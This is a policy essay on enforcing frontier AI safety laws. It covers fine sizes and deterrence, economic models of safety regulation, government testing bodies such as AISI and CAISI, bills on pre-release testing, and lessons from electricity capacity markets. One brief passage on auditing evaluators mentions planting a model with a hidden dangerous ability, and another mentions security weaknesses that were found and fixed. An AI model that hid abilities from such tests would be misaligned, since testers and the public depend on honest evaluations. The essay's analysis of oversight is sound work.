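A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, or about $1.67 billion a month, might expect a one-in-two chance of enforcement. Under the RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation lasting 30 days would cost it up to $90 million, so the expected fine is at most $45 million. The EU maximum would be 3 percent of yearly revenue, or $600 million, making the expected fine at most $300 million. A single violation of California's SB 53 would cost at most $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes, and the expected fine is at most $500,000.

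Now suppose the company could comply only by delaying a launch for a month to finish its tests. The expected fine equals 18 percent of a month's revenue under the EU maximum, 2.7 percent under New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill, and 0.03 percent under California's law. If the delay would cost the company more than the expected fine, the fine alone will not persuade it to wait. On these assumptions, the EU maximum could influence a launch date, the New York bill could do so if the delay would cost little, and California's fine could hardly do so at all.

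The example makes the fines look weaker than they are because it counts lost revenue as the cost of a delay, when the lost profit is smaller, and ignores customers who can't buy in March but may still buy in April. It also makes them look stronger by using the maximum fine each time, although a court or regulator may impose far less. Finally, it gives every authority the same one-in-two chance of succeeding. Nobody knows the real chance, because these laws have produced no record of fines from which to estimate it.

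The example also leaves out R, L and M. A company with $20 billion in revenue might care little about a $1 million fine but a great deal about a court finding that it lied about biological weapons. Many of the duties also cost very little to meet. Writing a transparency report or notifying an office of an incident takes some staff time, which may cost less than even a $1 million fine. The low American fines are therefore better suited to enforcing the paperwork that the laws mostly require than to enforcing expensive testing or delayed releases.

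### When companies treat a fine as a price

A penalty normally means the state wants the conduct to stop. If a company can pay a known sum and carry on, the penalty works more like a price, and some laws are deliberately designed this way.

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, requires electricity suppliers to hand in certificates in proportion to the power they sell. The regulator, Ofgem, issues the certificates to generators of renewable power, who sell them to suppliers. A supplier that is short of certificates can instead pay a fixed buy-out price for each missing one. The price started at £30 and had risen to £67.06 by 2025–26. At that price, a supplier that is 100,000 certificates short can meet its legal obligation in full by paying about £6.7 million. In the scheme's first year, suppliers covered about three-fifths of the obligation with certificates and paid the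 buy-out price for the rest.

The buy-out price limits what the policy can cost. If renewable power becomes scarce, suppliers pay the fixed sum instead of bidding up certificates without limit. Ofgem then shares the buy-out money among suppliers in proportion to the certificates they handed in. A supplier that buys one more certificate saves the buy-out price and gains a slightly larger share of the fund, so it has a stronger incentive to buy than the buy-out price alone would create.

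A buy-out price, which lets a company pay instead of meeting an obligation, suits renewable electricity because one megawatt-hour is about as good as another. If one supplier falls short, no one in particular is harmed, and the money can support generation elsewhere. But if an AI company pays to skip the biological-weapons tests on its newest model, another company's well-tested model doesn't make the first one safer. A buy-out price could make sense for contributions to shared facilities, where one company's money is as useful as another's, but not for a safeguard on a particular model.

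None of the AI laws lets a company pay instead of complying. A company fined under the RAISE Act must still comply, and it faces up to three times as much for its next violation. In practice, however, a developer with a large enough business can budget $3 million for fines and treat the duty as optional. The daily fines in the RAISE Act 2.0 would make this more expensive, since the total would grow until the company complied. But the company would know the maximum daily fine and could weigh it against the revenue from another day of sales. A company ordered to withdraw its model does not have that choice.

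### When a company can't pay

Some British suppliers collapsed before they had paid what they owed under the Renewables Obligation, and the surviving suppliers have repeatedly had to cover the gap. A company in that position is judgment-proof: it can't pay the full penalty, and the part it could never pay does nothing to deter it. If W is everything the company could pay, the condition becomes

C < p × (F or W, whichever is smaller)

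Once F exceeds W, raising it further has no effect on a company that weighs only money.

PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available. A plant that fails to deliver in an emergency owes a charge for every megawatt-hour it is short. PJM introduced these charges after a cold spell in January 2014, when 22 percent of its generating capacity was out of action. The threat of charges did not prevent a similar failure when Winter Storm Elliott hit the region on 23 and 24 December 2022. Almost a quarter of the capacity failed, most of it gas-fired, though PJM avoided blackouts.

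Comparing the two storms gives only weak evidence, because the weather and the gas supply also differed, but the deterrence condition suggests one reason for the failures. Emergencies had been rare in the years between, so a plant owner deciding whether to spend money on winter protection could assume the chance of a charge was close to zero. The charge was roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour, a rate PJM had based on the cost of building a new plant, not on what existing plants earned. The emergency lasted a total of about 23 hours, so a plant that failed throughout could owe several times its yearly payment for being available.

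PJM charged the owners about $1.8 billion. Many of them complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), arguing among other things that PJM had mishandled the emergency. In September 2023 PJM and the owners submitted a settlement that reduced the charges by 31.7 percent, to about $1.2 billion, and FERC approved it that December. The penalties were reduced even though they were close to automatic, with a formula set in advance and meters to show who had failed.

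Some owners could not wait for a settlement. Lincoln Power, which owned two gas-fired plants in Illinois, filed for bankruptcy in March 2023 with about $39 million in charges against it. Heritage Power, which owned older plants mainly in Pennsylvania, had filed in January while its charges were still pending, although it was also heavily in debt. Doubling the charge would not have given a company like Lincoln Power any more reason to prepare. PJM uses the charges to reward plants that deliver more than they promised, so when an owner can't pay, those plants may lose some of their reward.

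Any AI developer large enough to face the main fines in the American laws can easily pay them. The judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay what it owes, arises with compensation for serious harm and with developers that spend far more than they earn. The RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if it had not yet released a product. Such a company may have plenty of cash one year and none the next, so there may be nothing left to collect if a fine is imposed after a long court case.

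Counting affiliates' revenue towards the states' threshold does not by itself make a parent company pay the developer's fine, so a group could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators can reduce this risk by making parent companies liable or by requiring insurance. They can also penalise dangerous conduct before it does damage, while the company can still pay.

### Two formal models of safety rules

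Economists have also asked what happens when companies obey a rule. In the AI industry, one company usually builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it, so a rule for either the developer or the adapters changes what the other finds worth doing.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a single firm that adapts the developer's product for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how safe to make the product, and the adapting firm can make it safer. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

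In one example from their formulas, the developer and the adapting firm split the revenue equally, and every cost and revenue parameter equals 1. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of about 0.19. If the regulator requires only the adapting firm to reach 0.49, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the adapting firm must supply the full 0.49 before selling anything. The product's safety therefore falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the adapting firm's falls almost to zero.

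A lower minimum reduces safety more. At 0.38, the developer still does better by investing nothing, and safety falls by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version there is always some weak minimum that backfires, as long as both companies receive a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

The results change when the rule covers both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapting firm must reach 1, safety doubles and both profits rise to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this arrangement even without the rule, but neither could trust the other to keep to it, because the adapting firm would save money by cutting its contribution at the last moment. The regulation lets each rely on the other. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, although a company can also have less admirable reasons,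 such as burdening smaller competitors.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) finds no backfiring. Its model has one developer and several firms that use its product and compete for the same customers. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data to train the model to refuse harmful requests. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm then decides how much safety investment to add and, finally, how much to produce. Accidents become less frequent as total investment grows, but each extra unit prevents fewer accidents than the last.

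Without regulation, competition generally pushes the adapting firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The developer may invest too little, because its work makes every customer's product safer but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the adapting firms changes nothing if they already exceed it. A stricter one raises total investment, and the developer never invests less than before. A minimum standard for the developer never lowers the total, because the firms cut their own investment by no more than the developer adds. Higher fines for accidents also encourage investment. But all these measures reduce profits, and a very strict rule could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but need public money, which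 Tsoy suggests the government could partly recover by taxing the same companies.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and to their treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies divide the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing from saving the adapting firm money. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer invests, so a developer that has already done some of the safety work can charge a higher fee because its customers need to do less to comply.

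In both models, a rule should cover the developer as well as the firms that build on its products, or at least nothing is lost if it does. This only weakly supports the American state laws, because both models examine only minimum safety standards and those laws set none.

Neither model can show whether a $1 million fine is enough to deter a company, because both assume that deterrence already works. Laufer and colleagues treat the minimum standard as a limit that companies can't cross, and the word "weak" in their title refers to a low standard, not a low fine. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, backed by suitable audits and sufficiently large fines. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller, more regular failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. A company can learn from frequent small accidents how much safety is worth paying for, but it can't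 learn this from an event that may happen only once.

### Vague duties and unpayable harms

A fine can't enforce a duty so vague that nobody can prove a breach. If a company promises in its framework to "consider appropriate testing", it can run one quick test or none and still claim to have kept its word. The chance of a penalty is then close to zero, and raising the fine from $1 million to $1 billion would make little difference.

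Higher fines could make frameworks worse. A company answers only for what it has promised, so a larger fine gives it a stronger reason to promise little. New York could prevent this with its rule-making power, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists as one of the differences from California's law. Another approach, the proposed federal duty of care, would also be broad, but courts are used to deciding whether a company took reasonable care and could define that standard more firmly case by case. The first cases would probably come only after someone had been harmed.

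Fines and lawsuits also have limits as deterrents to very large harms. The $1 billion damage threshold in the states' definition of catastrophic risk is a thousand times California's maximum fine for a violation. Fines aren't meant to compensate victims, and the RAISE Act leaves claims under other laws intact, though it also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. After a pandemic, many of the people with the strongest claims would be dead. Claims from a disaster well above the threshold could also exceed everything the company owned. Its owners would then lose only their investment, whether the damage came to $50 billion or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

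## What governments buy and run for AI safety

A government that doubts that fines will change what companies do can arrange the safety work itself. AISI does this in Britain, and a small centre in the Commerce Department does it in the United States. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU has the European AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

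Each of these bodies has to decide what to measure, who should do the work and which supplier to use. It then has to get access to the model, judge the quality of the testing and persuade somebody to act on the result, and a purchase can fail at any of these steps.

### Deciding what to buy and who should do it

A government can order the wrong test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches ways of evaluating AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. Only a review of every step would reveal the mistake. If the government orders the simpler check, even an excellent supplier will deliver misleading information. A test can also go out of date, as AISI found when two models solved one that it had planned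 to use for months.

Next, the government chooses whether to use its own staff or hire a contractor. *The Proper Scope of Government* by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) is the best-known economic analysis of that choice and uses prisons as its main example. A contract can specify the number of guards and meals, but not everything that makes a prison well run, such as how guards behave when nobody is watching.

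In their model, the manager of a service can put effort into cutting costs (e) and into improving quality (i), and no contract can specify either. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Improvements are worth v(i) to the public. The best outcome for society is the one that maximises

c(e) − b(e) + v(i) − e − i

A contractor on a fixed price keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, it has to go back to the government and negotiate, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

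c(e) + ½v(i) − e − i

The loss of quality, b(e), does not appear in the contractor's sum, so the contractor cuts costs too far. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and can't pocket a saving. But the government could replace the manager and still keep part of the benefit, which leaves the manager with a weaker bargaining position. The manager maximises

(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + v(i)] − e − i

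where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government would lose by replacing the manager. Because λ/2 is at most a half, the public manager puts too little effort into both savings and improvements.

Suppose a government pays a firm a fixed price to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The firm could replace its senior biologists with recent graduates. Recruiting and training them would cost £100,000 and save £200,000 in pay, but the test would be worth £150,000 less to the public. The firm would make the change because it would gain £100,000, even though society would lose £50,000. A public manager with λ at one half would not, because they would get only a quarter of the £50,000 difference between the saving and the lost quality, or £12,500, which is less than the £100,000 cost of the change.

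Now suppose that a better test method would cost £150,000 to develop and be worth £400,000 to the public. The firm would develop it because it would receive half the value, or £200,000, but the public manager would not, because he or she would receive only £100,000. On these figures contracting is better, because the value of the new method outweighs the loss from the bad saving. If there were no new method to find, the public manager would be the better choice.

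Both halves of the example apply to AI testing. The quality of testing is hard to judge, because a report that a model failed at a task may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers gave up too soon. Hart and colleagues assume in their main economic model that a saving never destroys more value than it creates, but missing a weapons capability could do harm that far outweighs any saving on staff. This favours public employees. But tests also become outdated quickly, which makes new methods valuable and favours outside firms.

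A sensible compromise is for the government to contract out work it can inspect and keep the judgement in-house. AISI came close to this in its Zero Energy project, where SpecterOps, an outside security firm, helped build the cyber range, and AISI ran the models on it and interpreted their behaviour.

A government that uses contractors can find them through a tender. In 2025 the European AI Office published one worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety. It had six lots, most of them devoted to a type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This lets a small firm with expertise only in biological weapons bid for that lot alone. But few firms may know enough to bid, and those that do may also work for the developers whose models they would test. A tender can also take months, during which developers may release new models that the specification doesn't cover. A government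 can shorten the wait by approving several suppliers in advance and calling on them when a model is released.

### Getting access, checking the work and acting on it

The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency can buy cars from a dealer, but an AI tester who wants to examine a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, usually has to ask the developer for access.

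The British and American bodies both rely on voluntary agreements to get access to developers' models for testing. A developer can offer a few days of access instead of a few weeks, or leave out the version that matters most. Models that anyone can download can be tested without an agreement. In 2025 CAISI, the American body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it could run without the company's help.

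The EU has stronger powers because it backs its public testing with an obligation on developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to investigate a serious risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question. It can fine a company that refuses.

A government that buys safety testing has to decide whether to accept the results. A finding that a model is safe is harder to verify than a finding of danger, which another team can check fairly easily by repeating the attack. To check a finding of safety, the government can ask for complete records of every run to see how hard the testers tried. It can also give them a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. Both checks need public staff who understand the work, so a government that contracts out all its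 expertise will struggle to judge the results.

The last step is to act on the result. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within one business day. This voluntary arrangement worked because the fix was easy and the company wanted it. A company would have more reason to refuse a recommendation to delay a profitable model.

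Even a government that is willing to act may ignore its own testers. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then lifted them at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government's testing centre, CAISI, appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but no law required anyone involved in the decision to consult it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

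### Budgets, staff and output

The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, including money from a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years, and says that AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

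AISI's output is larger than the US centre's, as their budgets would suggest. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. These reports are an imperfect measure, since the companies wrote them and a government may keep sensitive findings secret.

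AISI has no regulatory powers either, so legal authority can't explain why it has had more influence. Its technical chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the NCSC. Money and political access both differ between the two countries, and comparing only two bodies can't show which matters more.

AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Grants are worth up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and AISI had chosen the first 60 projects. Some of the money comes from AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Grants suit research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance, but for the same reason the government can't demand its money back if the research produces nothing useful.

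In April 2026 the White House removed the US centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been filling in. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

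Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who would not be named, but their account is consistent with the earlier report, which cited a serving White House official.

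Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official cited in the October report blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The critics' concern and the hope for more prominence are both plausible. The centre's tests counted for little in June, when it was outside the president's circle. Moving closer could give the tests more weight but make them harder for outsiders to trust.

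The European AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also handle industrial policy and the rest of the Commission's AI work, so the number who can evaluate a frontier model is much smaller. That helps explain why the Office is buying evaluation help through a €9.08 million tender, an amount about equal to the US centre's regular annual budget.

States can buy capacity too. The $55 million for New York's research centre is more than five years of the US centre's regular budget. The centre's research could supply test methods and trained people, but the state would still need developers to hand over their unreleased models.

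### The House bill to put the US centre into law

Congress has never formally authorised the US centre, so an administration could close it without changing a statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give it a legal basis. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

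The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text put before the committee, would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year and could provide less. The section would expire five years after becoming law, so if the president signed the bill in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis about three months into fiscal year 2032.

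Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a procedural rule that kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. A broader draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had included $100 million a year for three years, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The US centre would have roughly a quarter of AISI's budget at $20 million and slightly more than AISI's at $100 million.

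The bill would leave testing voluntary. It would require the director to set up a process for agreements with developers, but would give the centre no power to make or enforce rules. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to publish information the company supplied.

Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use that information to regulate the company's related activities. If the centre learned from a developer's files that the company had broken its own safety framework, New York's attorney general apparently couldn't use those files in a case under the RAISE Act. This protection gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but it also means that the public body that knows most about a model could do little to help the authorities that enforce the developer's duties.

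### Mandatory tests with a deadline

A government can instead require developers to submit their models. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would do this. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

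The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had already criticised a similar deadline in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint would make an evaluation by the US centre compulsory, but the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the centre ran out of time. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It would therefore be weaker when the centre had many evaluations to do.

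| Measure | Who tests | Must developers submit models? | Time allowed | If the tests find a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | No | Up to 30 days of early access | The order creates no power to require approval |
| H.R. 9363 | The US centre | No | No limit | The centre can only advise |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The US centre | Yes | A limit set by law | The developer publishes the findings and its response |
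| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Yes | 30 days, possibly 30 more | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill addresses part of Khan's criticism. The NSA's recommendations would carry legal weight, and the agency has far more experience with classified cyber work than the US centre. But the bill still lets developers release an untested model if the testers fall behind.

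Suppose the NSA has four teams, and each needs 30 days to review one model. If companies submit eight models in the same week, the teams can review four in the first month and, with the extension, four in the second. If they submit twelve, four will reach the public without a completed review. Companies that watch each other's launches may well submit their models at about the same time, so an agency with enough staff for an average month could still miss deadlines.

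Thirty days is plenty of time to run a test that already exists. A typical run on AISI's Zero Energy range took less than a day. But the range took months to build, so the NSA would have to prepare its tests long before it saw the models. The law would also need to start the 60 days only when the developer had supplied everything the testers needed. Otherwise a company could use up that time by answering questions slowly.

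A deadline protects companies from an agency that is slow or short of money, and it gives the government a reason to hire more testers. Khan suggests either giving the evaluator enough money for its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The House bill allows one extension, followed by automatic permission. A stricter version could let the agency ask for more time on a model if early tests found something alarming, while letting companies release other models on schedule.

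The American AI Security Act, like other pending federal bills, will lapse in January unless it passes first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers starting that month. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

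### How the case for procurement holds up

Classified expertise is probably the best reason for governments to test models themselves. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But government testers don't necessarily have access to expertise held elsewhere in government. The Commerce Department assigned the US centre to lead unclassified evaluations when it renamed the centre in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. H.R. 9363 would let the centre do classified ones too. Khan warns that the government would first need secure computers, clearances for the centre's staff and ways for other agencies to share their data, and that these arrangements don't yet exist in a usable form.

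Khan thinks the government could do the testing without a large private industry of assessors. With only about five frontier developers to cover, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions of their models, and that a mix of public and private testers would then make sense.

Pay is a serious obstacle to hiring. Kratsios told Congress that the experts the centre needs can easily earn more at private companies, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 25 people and leaves nothing for secure computers. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit but later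 withdrew the proposal. Khan points out that running tests is fairly cheap, so most of any extra money would have to go on people and classified facilities.

The people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many will want to go back. A public tester who hopes to work at OpenAI, for example, has a reason to be lenient with it. Khan therefore wants rules that bar staff from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they have tested. Such rules protect independence but make recruitment even harder.

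Public testers have an advantage over privately hired evaluators because they don't depend on developers for fees. But where testing is voluntary, they need developers to give them access, so a public body that embarrasses a company may have more trouble getting its next model. The Alignment Project's corporate donors pose a smaller risk because they fund research, not AISI's tests of their products.

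The American record shows that a public body also needs protection from politicians. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny consider politicians with selfish motives, and find that the case for public employees is stronger when contracts are awarded corruptly and weaker when politicians overpay public employees in return for political support. Their model doesn't cover a government that would prefer not to publish a test result. H.R. 9363 would make the US centre harder to abolish, but it gives the director no fixed term and leaves the director to decide whether to publish. A president who could remove a director after four days would still have much influence over what the centre published.

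Yearly budgets add to the uncertainty. The US centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three consecutive fiscal years while the models it tests became far more capable. A specialist deciding whether to leave a company, or a contractor deciding whether to build a secure laboratory, has to guess whether Congress will fund the work the year after next. A multi-year authorisation would help a little, but only a multi-year contract or a dedicated source of money, such as industry fees, would remove the uncertainty.

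The benefits of shared methods also depend on publication. AISI released Inspect, its free evaluation software, in 2024. Other evaluators now use it, including METR, a research group that tests AI models, so one publicly funded tool has saved many organisations from building their own. Some work must stay secret, such as a test that contains instructions for making a pathogen. But Transformer's sources say that the US centre has kept testing models since it stopped publishing its assessments, so American taxpayers are paying for results that most outside researchers can't see or build on.

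## How electricity and oil regulators decide how much reserve is needed

Every year, electricity regulators decide how much capacity to pay for, a question Congress left open for the US testing centre. They decide how many power plants should stand ready in case of a very cold evening, and who should pay the owners to keep them open.

A power plant normally earns money by selling electricity. A plant that runs for only a few hours a year may not sell enough to cover its costs, and its owner will then close it unless someone pays to keep it available. Economists call this shortfall "missing money". France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes the problem in *Avis n° 25-A-14 du 12 décembre 2025* (2025). A country has to choose how much risk of a blackout it will accept. The authority adds that this needn't be zero, which would require keeping enough plants to meet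 even the most improbable peak in demand.

Regulators write that choice down as a reliability standard. According to the French energy regulator, CRE (2026), shortages in France must average less than three hours a year, and the power cuts used to deal with them must average less than two. Great Britain also uses a three-hour limit, and the American grid operator PJM plans for no more than one day of shortage in ten years.

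A standard of this kind can come from comparing two costs. Suppose that keeping one more megawatt ready costs €60,000 a year, and that customers lose €20,000 for each megawatt-hour they need and don't get. The extra megawatt saves them €20,000 in every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying as long as the system expects more than three such hours a year:

hours of shortage to accept = yearly cost of one megawatt ÷ cost of one megawatt-hour not supplied

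The system operator then estimates how much capacity would meet the standard, using demand forecasts, records of cold winters and plant breakdown rates.

### Central buyers and supplier obligations

Under one approach, a central buyer secures the whole amount. It forecasts peak demand for the system, adds a margin and holds an auction where plant owners offer capacity. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator recommends how much to buy and the energy secretary decides. The main auction takes place about four years ahead, and a second one a year ahead allows for changes in the forecast. PJM makes its own forecast and normally holds its main auction about three years ahead.

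The alternative is a supplier obligation, under which each company that sells electricity must secure enough capacity to meet its own customers' peak demand. France used this approach from January 2017. RTE, the national grid operator, certified how much power each plant could provide at the peak and gave the owner that many capacity guarantees. The European Commission described these guarantees as tradable and transferable. Each supplier had to estimate its customers' demand and buy enough guarantees to match.

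California also puts the duty on suppliers but leaves them less to estimate. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), must set capacity requirements for every supplier under its jurisdiction, according to CPUC's *Decision Refining the Resource Adequacy Program*. Each supplier then shows the regulator that it has bought its share. MCE (2020), a community-run supplier, reports filing its proof for 2021 on 2 November 2020. The filing had to cover three assigned quantities: capacity for the whole system, flexible capacity, which can change output quickly, and local capacity inside areas that outside power lines can't fully supply.

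| Scheme | Who estimates the need | Who contracts | Who is charged for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The system operator advises and the energy secretary decides | The central buyer | Plants that fail to deliver |
| PJM | PJM | PJM | Plants that fail to deliver |
| France until 2026 | Each supplier, for its own customers | Each supplier | Suppliers without enough guarantees, and plants that fall short of their certified amount |
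| France from November 2026 | RTE and CRE advise and the energy minister decides | RTE | Plants that break their availability commitments |
| California | State agencies and the grid operator | Each supplier, except for most local capacity | Suppliers that buy too little, which may also have to pay for backup power |

Customers ultimately pay for the reserve under every scheme. Under a central buyer, however, a supplier can't be at fault for buying too little, because it is only billed for the reserve that the central buyer purchases. If the plants deliver what they promised and there is still a blackout, the forecast was wrong, and no company owes a penalty for that.

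### Why France gave up its supplier obligation

France started with suppliers because they were assumed to be better than the grid operator at predicting their customers' consumption and better placed to reduce it (CRE, *Délibération N°2021-292*, 2021). A supplier that persuaded customers to use less on cold evenings would need fewer guarantees. Frequent trading was also supposed to keep purchases in line with the latest forecasts.

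RTE reviewed the first three years, 2017 to 2019, and found that much of this hadn't happened. Payments to customers for cutting their demand grew mainly because of separate government tenders. Suppliers were meant to use their own tariffs to encourage customers to cut demand, but those reductions fell.

The review also found that suppliers had left nearly 5 gigawatts of their obligation uncovered when the delivery year began. Suppliers could trade guarantees from four years before the delivery year until three years after it, and some waited, so France wasn't necessarily 5 gigawatts short of power. But an owner deciding in the summer whether to keep an old plant open for the winter can't count on finding a buyer the following year.

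These late purchases also distorted the price. The uncovered 5 gigawatts were left out of the trading that set the reference price, and many plant owners asked for more than their missing money. The largest producer's minimum price became in effect a floor for the auctions. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, a further RTE consultation in 2022 concluded that it was hard to see how prices were formed and called the decentralised design into question. The electricity industry association, UFE (2022), cited the uncovered 5 gigawatts when it told RTE that it favoured defining the national need centrally.

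There was also evidence that the scheme overpaid. It paid for about 90 gigawatts of capacity, but RTE estimated that it had kept open at most 3.5 gigawatts that the country needed and would otherwise have lost. Most of the rest, including nuclear plants and dams that were already profitable, would have been available anyway. CRE reports that the added security was worth €100 million to €300 million a year, while customers transferred about €1 billion a year to plant owners. Even if the scheme saved the full 3.5 gigawatts, that is roughly €290,000 a year for each megawatt saved. The scheme may also have lowered electricity prices somewhat, which RTE's cost estimate left out.

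Paying every plant gives all of them a reason to be working on the coldest days. It also spares the government from judging which owners are bluffing when they threaten to close. But this cost came from the decision to pay all plants, and a central buyer that does the same will also bear it.

The French government moved to a central buyer anyway. Maurel, Sansu and colleagues tried to strike the reform from the budget in October 2024 (*Amendement N° I-1961*), but it became law in Article 19 of the Finance Act for 2025. The European Commission approved the new scheme on 22 December 2025, finding that it is necessary, that its payments match what plants need, and that it selects plants through open bidding (*Commission approves reform of French capacity mechanism for security of electricity supply*). The Commission also found that the scheme follows the best practices in its 2025 state aid framework,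 which offers faster approval to capacity schemes that meet a list of criteria. Its announcement did not compare the scheme with the supplier obligation, so the case against that older design comes mainly from RTE and CRE.

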